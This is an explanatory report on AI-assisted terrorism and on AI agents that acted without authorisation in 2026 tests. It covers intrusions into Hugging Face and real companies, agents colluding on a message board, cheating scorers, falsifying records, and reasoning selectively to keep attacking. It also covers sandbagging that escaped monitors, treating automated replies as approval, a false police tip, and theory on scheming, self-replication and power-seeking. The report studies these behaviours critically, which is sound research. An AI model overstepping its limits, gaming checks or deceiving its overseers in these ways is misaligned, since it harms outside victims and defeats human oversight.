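On 1 January 2025, a serving US soldier acting alone blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself, and the explosion slightly injured seven people. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him publicly available information and warnings. In May 2025, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. The FBI said he had used an AI chat program to look for information about explosives. In both cases, investigators established that the attacker had consulted AI, but not that he would have failed without it.

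The suspect in an April 2025 shooting that killed two people at Florida State University allegedly discussed his plans with ChatGPT, according to an article on the House Homeland Security Committee's website. A year later, Florida opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over accusations that the chatbot had advised him, according to *OpenAI is under scrutiny after two mass shooters used ChatGPT* (Bond, 2026), an article for the US broadcaster NPR. The investigation doesn't prove those accusations, but it could bring the conversations into court, where a judge or jury might examine what they contributed.

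The largest published count comes from Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article about its research, reports more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant. The cases involved at least 11 tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths, which does not mean that AI caused those deaths. The count could include both an attacker who asked a chatbot one useful question and one who planned for weeks with its help.

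In summer 2025 and early 2026, the researcher Antonia Juelich interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist terrorist group in Nigeria. She reports in Homeland Security News Wire that, according to them, the group had used leading AI systems since 2023 to handle captured weapons, improve its bombs, study failed attacks and avoid detection. A former commander told her that "AI gives you accuracy." Interviews like these can reveal uses that no company has noticed or disclosed. But former fighters may misremember or exaggerate, and their accounts cannot show how much of any improvement came from AI rather than from other things the group learned over the same years.

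Juelich does not think these uses have reached the level of the catastrophic mass-casualty attacks that officials and AI companies warn about. Her findings are broadly compatible with the view in Homeland Security News Wire's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* that AI can make terrorists more efficient, but with limited evidence that it significantly increases what they can do. Former members told her that AI had played an important part in learning to arm drones, and she adds that small improvements can build up into new capabilities. If they do, an analyst who looks for one decisive piece of advice from a chatbot might miss most of the effect.

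### Why the record is incomplete

Companies report on their own users, and outsiders can rarely check what they say. A company has more reason to publish cases in which it caught the attacker than cases it noticed too late. It may also benefit from the impression that its models are powerful. The Mexican case is a useful exception because a separate company, Gambit, investigated it, although Gambit also sells security services.

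Open-weight models leave a larger gap, because their developers do not see the conversations. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists getting better information about how people use these models among the field's unsolved problems. Almost all the cases above involve Claude or ChatGPT. That might be because attackers prefer them, or because many attackers use open-weight models and nobody notices. Police sometimes recover conversations from a suspect's devices, but *Guardrails Under Test* points out that prosecutions reflect conduct from months or years earlier.

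Even a complete list of cases would not show how much AI had helped, because criminal cases, unlike the uplift trials, have no comparison group working without AI. Anthropic judges uplift by an operation's speed, scale and depth, which is sensible but requires estimating what the same people would have done without Claude.

Tests of chatbots do not fill this gap. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. Its investigators obtained information that could help with an attack from all four, in less than 12 hours of testing each, and considered the resulting plans largely viable. But MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* explains that the investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular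 AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that Anthropic questioned whether the test showed any advantage over an ordinary internet search. The GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful. Anthropic's objection is fair, but it applies equally to the company's own case reports.

Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 AI models and ran equivalent web searches to see what a competent person could find. About a third of the answers gave real assistance beyond the search results. The test used single questions with no follow-up, so a persistent user might obtain more. But the graders assessed only text, and the laboratory trial with novices showed that better information does not always produce a better result.

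The recorded number of cases is probably too low, because it misses hidden use of open-weight models. AI may also have contributed less to any recorded case than it appears, because there is no comparison with what would have happened without it. The record is therefore good evidence that criminals and extremists want to use AI and have found ways to do so, but much weaker evidence of how many attacks would not have happened otherwise.

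### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

In October 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs published a pre-mortem on AI-enabled terrorism. In a pre-mortem, analysts imagine that something has gone badly wrong and work backwards to the likely causes. This one defines a major event as a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Its co-author Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, says in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that the researchers chose these thresholds because certain frontier AI laws use them to define critical incidents or risks.

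Because either condition is enough, a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify. Casper considers the evidence on cyber capability stronger than the evidence on biological or chemical weapons, where there is less open research and no major incident so far. He says that people involved in one attack in India, apparently the November 2025 car explosion near Delhi's Red Fort, had consulted models about poisons such as ricin. The explosion killed more than a dozen people, but none died from poison, so any such advice did not cause the deaths. The Mexican intrusion would not clearly qualify either, because press accounts give the number of records stolen rather than the financial damage, and data theft is not necessarily terrorism.

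The researchers expect a major incident to involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. A closed model runs only on its developer's servers, and Casper thinks trained refusals, filters and account monitoring together can make it very difficult, though not impossible, to misuse. Retraining an open-weight model to stop refusing requests costs at most a few thousand dollars. Casper says Hugging Face alone hosts about 15,000 models with their refusals removed.

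Tech Against Terrorism's results support part of this argument. Two models whose safeguards had been deliberately removed complied with 89% and 100% of harmful requests. Among ordinary models, however, whether a model was open or closed mattered less, and the open-weight Falcon3 and Claude were the two safest. The danger of open-weight models seems to come mainly from people's ability to modify them, and less from how they behave on release.

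The recorded cases fit the researchers' prediction poorly, since most involve closed models from leading companies. The GAO also got past the safeguards of four such models within hours. This evidence does not refute the prediction, because misuse of open-weight models is very hard to detect and none of the recorded cases clearly reached the researchers' threshold. But it suggests that the "poorly safeguarded" category may be wider than a reader would assume, and may have included some of the best-known chatbots as recently as spring 2026.

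Casper sees credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now". He estimates that open-weight models are about six months behind closed ones, and that one might match the cyber capability of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. The six-month lag is within the range AISI estimated in July, but a direct test gives less support to the Christmas date. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July 2026, on a 32-step attack. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American systems reached 28.5. Kimi K3 is also too large to run on home hardware, although a group could rent computers or use a hosting service.

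Casper also says that a major incident will happen eventually, because harmful AI capabilities have so far always spread. But a capability can spread without terrorists choosing to use it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, notes that guns and bombs accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade, and that a group loses time, money and reputation when an experiment fails. *Guardrails Under Test* largely accepts that terrorists prefer cheap, simple and reliable tools, but argues that an open-weight model without safeguards is becoming one.

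## What would have to be true for an AI system to cause a catastrophe on its own

In the recorded cases of misuse, a person supplied the motive and chose the victims. For an AI system to cause a catastrophe without such a person, four conditions would have to be met at the same time. The system would need the ability to do the harm, a propensity to act against its operators' wishes, and access to whatever it had to use or damage, such as computers, money or machinery. People would also have to fail to stop it in time.

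The route-planning agent met all four conditions on a small scale. It was able to break into a server, it did so without permission, it could get hold of a password, and nobody checked on it until Monday. If any one of these conditions had been missing, the wards would have kept their records. A catastrophe would require much more, for example an agent that spread faster than engineers could remove it.

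The conditions also affect one another. An agent that is good at hacking can widen its own access, as the route-planning agent did when it used one password to get through two networks. Skill at concealment leaves people less time to react.

As Wiener argued, the power to stop a machine is of little use to people who don't know when to use it. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a method from safety-critical industries that treats accidents as failures of control. Whoever is in charge needs feedback about what the system is doing, a correct picture of its state and a working means to intervene, all without too much delay. The delivery company had no feedback over the weekend, and the hospital's administrators lost their means to intervene when the agent changed their passwords. Control can fail this way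 even if every component works as designed. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether the method would work for AI far more capable than today's.

### Why one test cannot settle the question

Many of the most detailed tests measure ability. In AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026), the two OpenAI models attacked Zero Energy, a well-secured simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both took control of it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

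This is strong evidence of ability, and a large advance since the spring, when models were attacking badly protected networks. But AISI told the models to attack, so the result is no evidence that they would attack unasked. AISI also gave them a connection to the network and disabled their safeguards, and a configuration error gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network had automated protection but no security staff. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, cautions that the results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

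A test of disposition measures whether a model would try to escape, but not whether it could succeed. A model that keeps trying and always fails would not cause a catastrophe on its own, and neither would a highly capable model that never tries. Averaging scores for capability and disposition would therefore not help a developer judge the risk.

OpenAI had to address both capability and disposition when it concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cyber capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists two routes to severe harm that its safeguards must cover: malicious people using the model, and the model taking unauthorised action. The same ability matters for both routes, but only the second depends on the model's disposition.

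Disposition can also distort a test of ability, because the test only works if the model tries. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on some safety research tasks and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. A low score might therefore mean either that a model can't do a task or that it didn't try.

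### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, combined conditions like these into a single argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) and put a probability on each step. He considers whether AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He counts this as an existential catastrophe if it drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically have, even if people survive.

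Carlsmith argues that an AI system that plans well has a reason to acquire money, computing power and freedom from interruption, because these help with almost any goal. If its goal conflicts with what people want, it also has a reason to resist being stopped. He contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

The argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. Each probability in the table is conditional on the earlier premises being true, and the last column gives the product of the probabilities up to that row.

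| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
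| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's estimates together gives about a 5% chance of the final catastrophe. They also imply a 13.5% chance, less often quoted, of damage above $1 trillion, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. The 5% figure is lower because it allows for people regaining control after a disaster.

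Carlsmith treated his original estimate as imprecise. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The total can also change with later events. Someone who is now certain that companies can build such systems and have strong reasons to do so would multiply only the probabilities of the other four premises. That gives 9.9%, even though their view of how dangerous the systems would be has not changed.

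#### Objections to the multiplication

Carlsmith discusses several ways a calculation like this can go wrong. One is that people don't fully imagine the earlier premises coming true. If AI systems had already done $1 trillion of damage by seeking power, the technical problem would have proved hard and the precautions would have failed. Permanent disempowerment might then look much more likely than it does now.

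The number of premises can also affect the result, because people hesitate to give any claim a very high probability. Someone who gives each premise 80% gets an overall probability of 33% with five premises and 11% with ten, even if both lists describe the same events. Carlsmith reworked his argument with three premises and again got about 5%. He found this only modestly reassuring, since he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

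A catastrophe could also happen if a premise were false, for example if researchers built a dangerous system out of curiosity without any strong incentive. The Alignment Newsletter therefore describes the 5% as a lower bound. This depends on the six probabilities being accurate, and if one of them is much too high, the true risk could be below 5%.

In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland objects that Carlsmith lists what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, rather than what must go right for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If safety requires a technical solution, its adoption by every leading developer, and its continued use as systems improve, and each has an 80% chance, then the chance of failing to reach safety is 49%. Lifland thinks Carlsmith's framing may bias readers towards low estimates. He notes a similar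 concern from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who thought it might be more natural to see several alternative routes to disaster than a single chain.

This objection has some force, but a writer can lengthen a list of things that must go right as easily as a list of things that must go wrong. In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith defends his approach by arguing that a single guess about the conclusion can hide how many separate things have to be true. He also thinks his own figure may be too high, because very specific stories about the future usually turn out wrong and because most of the people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it.

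The six probabilities seem more useful for finding disagreements than for setting a budget. Two people who estimate the risk at 1% and 30% may agree about nearly everything except whether training can remove the tendency to seek power, a question researchers can investigate.

#### Objections to the premises about power-seeking

The premise about incentives was probably the easiest to question in 2021. Companies might have met their needs with collections of specialised programs that did not plan as a whole. Carlsmith put the chance that the premise was false at 20%, mostly because of this possibility. It looks less likely today because companies sell general-purpose agents whose main attraction is that they can plan and act for hours.

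A better objection is that a system may not plan far ahead. The route-planning agent needed computing power only until Monday morning. An agent with a short task may do harm to finish it, but it has much less reason to seek lasting power. Carlsmith accepts that limited time horizons could keep the damage small. This is reassuring only to the extent that companies keep giving agents short tasks, and they have commercial reasons to give them longer ones.

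Training might also remove the tendency to seek power. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that strong selection against visible power-seeking would do much to remove it. A system could get round such training by deception only if it cared about what happens after its release, expected to benefit from being released, and avoided detection, which is a fairly specific combination. But trainers can penalise only the behaviour they notice, so the same training could favour a system that hides its power-seeking well.

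Even if the tendency survives training, people may react before it does the greatest harm. Carlsmith expects a good number of warning shots, smaller failures that alert people to the danger. Developers also have strong reasons to avoid damage on a $1 trillion scale, including liability, regulation and their own safety. He still gives this premise a 65% probability, because he expects the less careful developers to go ahead and put pressure on the others. The incidents of 2026 are an early test of how developers respond to warnings.

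Carlsmith is cautious about the popular comparison of humans to chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Chimpanzees also had no part in designing humans, whereas people choose how to build and train AI systems.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises and includes situational awareness as a precondition. Some systems would have to be able to identify themselves as AI systems and detect whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can test for this in existing models, which they cannot do for most of the argument.

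### Tests of the skills for self-replication

An AI system that could copy itself to other computers would be much harder to stop, because switching off one machine would leave the copies running. RepliBench, a benchmark developed by AISI, measures the skills this would require, which it divides into obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of the model's own weights, setting up a working copy elsewhere and keeping that copy running. Researchers instruct the models to attempt separate tasks in controlled environments.

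The institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that leading models' success rate on such tasks had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The report cautioned that real self-replication would require a model to complete several steps in sequence undetected, which the tested models did not appear able to do. The chances multiply, as with the stages of a human attack, so a model with a 60% chance of completing each of four independent steps would complete all four only about 13% of the time.

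Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* adds that AISI had seen these abilities only under tightly controlled conditions, and that no tested model had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. That changed in July 2026, when agents in AISI's tests took unauthorised action against real people, although this is not evidence that any of them would try to copy itself.

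The 60% figure is also old, since it describes models from 2025. The Zero Energy result suggests that current models would find some of the component tasks easier. It is weaker evidence about obtaining money or keeping a copy running for months, which require different skills and involve dealing with banks, cloud companies and others who can refuse to cooperate.

### Tests of scheming

Scheming means pursuing goals that the developer did not intend while hiding this from people. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2025) measured "covert actions", a broader category that is easier to measure and includes secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. It used 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments.

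The researchers then trained the models to read and reason about a set of principles against scheming before acting. In OpenAI's o3 model, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. When the researchers changed that reasoning, models took fewer covert actions if the change made them more aware of being tested, and more if it made them less aware. Some of the improvement might therefore have come from models behaving better because they recognised a test, and the researchers could not determine how much.

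This problem, known as evaluation awareness, has since become more serious. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its test environments had identified the institute by name, worked out who a human operator was and reconstructed part of its research timeline. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz thinks it is safe to assume that future versions will always know when they are being tested unless OpenAI changes course. The finding does not support a claim that strong, but a developer would be unwise to assume that future versions will not know.

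One way around the problem has been to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* describes a test with more than 13,000 tasks in which OpenAI measured how well models could alter this reasoning on request. For reasoning of medium length, GPT-5.5 succeeded 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. The researchers asked for the changes, so the result measures ability, not a wish to deceive. It still weakens the evidence from any test that depends on reading what the model writes.

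### The GPT-6 Astra simulation

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a September 2026 test of whether a model would attack outsiders without being asked to. AISI gave the model a cybersecurity exercise in which other language models simulated the surrounding computers and people. No action reached a real system. AISI turned off the filters that normally block harmful cyber activity so that it could see what the model would attempt.

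In an AISI exercise, GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, in which an intruder tampers with software that the victim trusts, in 29.2% of runs. The exercise did not call for such an attack, and the targets were outside its scope. GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of runs. GPT-5.5 never did, but AISI ran fewer tests on it. In some runs, GPT-6 Astra invented identities to deceive simulated developers and used false accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

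The model often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that an automated reply told the model to use its best judgement. The model sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A company that relies on its agents to ask before doing anything risky would need to make sure that a person answers.

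These results are evidence of what the model tends to do, but only weak evidence of what it can do. Language models played the victims, so a "completed" attack means one that worked in the simulation. In AISI's July tests, a real maintainer rejected the malicious code. The simulated attacks also don't show that GPT-6 Astra seeks power for its own sake. According to IT Brief UK, AISI attributed the similar behaviour in July to the agent's persistent pursuit of its assigned objective. That explanation fits Carlsmith's idea that a system will use whatever helps it reach its goal, but it doesn't yet fit his picture of a system that works to keep power over people.

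OpenAI's own tests gave a much more favourable impression of GPT-6 Astra. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra also produced about half as many serious warnings of misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* adds that Apollo Research found the model much less likely to falsify data.

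OpenAI has a commercial interest in good results, but both sets of findings can be accurate. AISI built its test around a failure seen in earlier incidents, while OpenAI's programming simulation covered a wide range of ordinary work. A model might behave better than its predecessor in most situations and worse in a particular one. The rare situation could matter more than the average for the risk of catastrophe, especially when companies run a model millions of times.

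### Do contrived tests create the behaviour they find?

Critics often say that researchers produce bad behaviour by setting up situations that invite it. The software developer Simon Willison made this point about AISI's July tests. AISI had given the agents internet access and disabled the filters against cyberattacks, and Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that they then attacked real targets. OpenAI notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the open internet, and AISI regards this as a possible contributing cause of the attacks.

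AISI's September simulation partly tests this explanation. When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra that anything not specifically listed was out of scope, complete attacks became much less common, as Financial Express reports. The unclear instructions had therefore caused much of the behaviour. But ambiguity cannot explain why the model still occasionally carried out a complete attack after the clarification, or why, in many of the original runs, it went beyond limits that its reasoning had already identified.

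The artificial set-up alone also cannot explain why one model attacked more often than another under the same conditions. And such tests don't always find the behavior they are designed to detect. In an earlier AISI study, researchers tested whether four models would sabotage safety research and confirmed no sabotage by any of them, according to Nexairi Mentis, although two of the models often refused to take part in the research.

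Disabling safeguards is reasonable if the aim is to measure disposition, because a filter that blocks every attack would make a reckless model look the same as a careful one. But the result describes the model without one of its main protections. The 29.2% figure is therefore not the chance that GPT-6 Astra will attack an outsider on an ordinary working day, since OpenAI's normal safeguards should block many such attempts and few ordinary jobs resemble a hacking exercise.

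AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its results. A model that suspects a test might behave better because it expects someone to be watching, as in the study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, or worse because it concludes that nobody real can be hurt. This criticism applies less well to AISI's July exercise, in which AISI recorded similar conduct on the live internet. A test realistic enough to satisfy every critic would need real targets and no safeguards, and the July exercise ended up close to those conditions.

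## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents acted without instruction

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into the systems of outside organisations without instruction. Almost all the known cases happened while a company or a government institute was training or testing a model, and most of the tests were hacking exercises. The recorded harm was modest. The incidents matter mainly as evidence of what agents do when a task is hard and nobody is watching, and specialists interpret that evidence differently.

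### Cases that came to light late

Several early incidents became known only months later. In January, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems during a hacking exercise, but Anthropic did not discover this until August. In May, Google's Gemini breached three companies. In June, an OpenAI agent gained access to the Medicare portal of Services Australia, which runs the country's public health insurance payments. TechRadar reports that Google took about four months to confirm the breaches and that OpenAI notified Australia after 84 days. TechRadar lists both cases as unauthorised actions during training or evaluation, but does not describe the tasks or the damage.

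Evidence can be lost during delays like these. According to TechRadar, organisations typically keep their activity logs for 90 days. A victim with that policy would have had six days left to examine the logs in the Australian case and none in Google's.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The largest incident began on 8 July, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden code, called a flag, as proof. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company used fewer safeguards than in its public products because it wanted to measure what the models could do. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without open internet access.

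Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, since OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Agents that got stuck on these 198 looked for ways to cheat. Agents also improvised a message board to communicate with each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files. The three investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems.

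Within hours, the agents found a way to produce correct flags without solving the tasks. But after reading a paper about the test, they wrongly concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. So they tried to find out how the scorer worked, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the method, so the intrusion could not have improved their scores.

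The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Some copied private test data into a public dataset. Agents also took administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters before the company noticed on 19 July. OpenAI says its products and customers' data were unaffected.

Wijk and colleagues conclude from the agents' written reasoning that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating and were generally inclined to help their peers. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack quickly took part. One agent judged the activity malicious and refused. OpenAI describes another that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system.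 A third agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained falsified records of the agents' actions, and all of these falsifications were small tests. In the cases they saw, the agents' reasoning about such tampering concerned the scorer. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the investigation that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. He attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest to an unreleased research model.

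Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several earlier warning signs. Agents first used an improvised message board during training in May. Later that month, an internal team saw this and some unauthorised internet access. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know about the board or understand its significance. Their repairs erased it by chance, but agents rebuilt it within days after OpenAI restarted its tests.

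The three outside investigators, who took no payment, spent a total of six days at OpenAI and saw more than a thousand transcripts. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its planned remedies or the full extent of the intrusion. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. Their work independently supports the account of how the agents behaved, but most of what is known about OpenAI's own mistakes comes from OpenAI.

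### Anthropic's breached organisations

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which had led to intrusions into three real organisations. In each of the six, the model's task was to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of information. The prompt stated that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding with the evaluation partner. The prompt did not specify which systems were off limits.

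In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It obtained passwords and access to several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to enter its database. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before it recognised that the company was real and stopped. Anthropic could initially reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

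In September, Anthropic published a deeper assessment. After finding the January incident, it had widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted some of its victim's records, and it withdrew the July explanation that the models had attacked real systems because they believed everything was simulated.

Anthropic reran the models from various points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the signs that it was on the real internet became clearer, and stopped only when they were unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same computer output without the earlier context were much more likely to interpret it as coming from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned selectively in favour of continuing its task. The research model's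 original decision to stop looked less reassuring because it carried on in most of the reruns.

### The UK test runs

Between 25 and 28 July, the AI Security Institute's agents exceeded their task by using their internet access against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models, carried out to compare two simulated networks. The agents had to solve a hacking challenge inside the simulation. AISI had deliberately given them internet access, mainly so that they could download tools, so they didn't have to escape from anything to get online. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

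AISI recorded 19 such actions in ten runs. Besides the attempt to push malicious code into a public software project, an agent sent harmful files to real people and planted hidden instructions where other AI systems might read them. One agent left public notes offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI investigated and found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases this depended on alert people rather than any technical barrier.

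AISI's own errors created some of the pressure. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond it. In other runs, agents behaved the same way even though they had everything they needed for the intended solution. AISI also acknowledges that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for older models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It planned a review by METR. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed further cases on the same day as AISI.

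### Meta and the autumn disclosures

Meta soon disclosed a case similar to Anthropic's. A testing error gave one of Meta's models internet access, and the model exploited a vulnerability at another company, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. The Indian Express reports that in September, OpenAI disclosed six more instances of unexpected or concerning behaviour and announced a system for reporting them.

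In the next notable case, which involved no hacking, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to Philadelphia police on 18 July. The model was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it came to a police page about the murder, and it claimed to have seen someone who matched the description. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms.

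The false homicide tip went to the police department's spam folder and never reached a detective. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The department found no intrusion into its systems but called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic described the impact as minimal. The Greek news report *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, from Reporter.gr, also includes the company's warning that the same behaviour could do much more harm in stronger models.

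### What the counts measure

The total of about 30 disclosed cases in TechRadar is hard to interpret because organisations count different things.

| Case | What happened | Out of | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | About 700 agents joined the attack | Tens of thousands of agents | Meant to be offline; reduced safeguards |
| Anthropic's July review | 6 runs led to intrusions | 141,006 runs | Meant to be offline; product safeguards off |
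| AISI's tests | 10 runs included unsanctioned actions | 122 runs | Deliberately online; cyber filters off |

Anthropic's figure comes to about one run in 23,500, and AISI's to about one in 12. Mythos 5 was involved in both, so the model alone can't explain the nearly 2,000-fold difference. AISI repeated a difficult challenge on machines with open internet access. Anthropic's total covers a much broader set of exercises, presumably including many that its models could solve as intended.

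It is fairer to compare the models within AISI's tests, where Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. But those runs were not fully independent, because later agents used material that earlier ones had left online. The 700 agents at Hugging Face also read one another's messages, so they did not make 700 separate decisions to attack.

Companies were searching old records, so the disclosures do not show that incidents became more frequent from July onwards. Anthropic found a January case this way in August. A developer that has not searched its records would have nothing to report.

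These figures do not measure how often products on sale fail. Anthropic found that the cyber filters in one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents, and AISI knows of no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. But incidents in testing still matter, because companies run large numbers of agents internally, sometimes with weaker safeguards than their customers get, and every victim in these cases was outside the company or institute that ran the test.

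### Misaligned models or careless companies

In a September 2026 essay on their site AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe two views of the incidents. Many people in AI safety see a crisis of alignment and expect agents to learn to hide their reasoning, so that incidents become more common and more damaging as capabilities improve. Most cybersecurity practitioners blame companies for failing to take basic precautions.

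The alignment camp can point to how widespread the behaviour is. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, told Scientific American that companies have multibillion-dollar incentives to prevent it and still can't. He thinks this makes it more likely to be a stubborn problem than a quirk of one company's training. OpenAI's investigation found a possible cause in a training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face attack. Elaborate forms of cheating became more common during that run, and the training then reinforced them. If that is the cause, the model's behaviour at Hugging Face was partly learned, and a better-sealed test would have hidden it without removing it.

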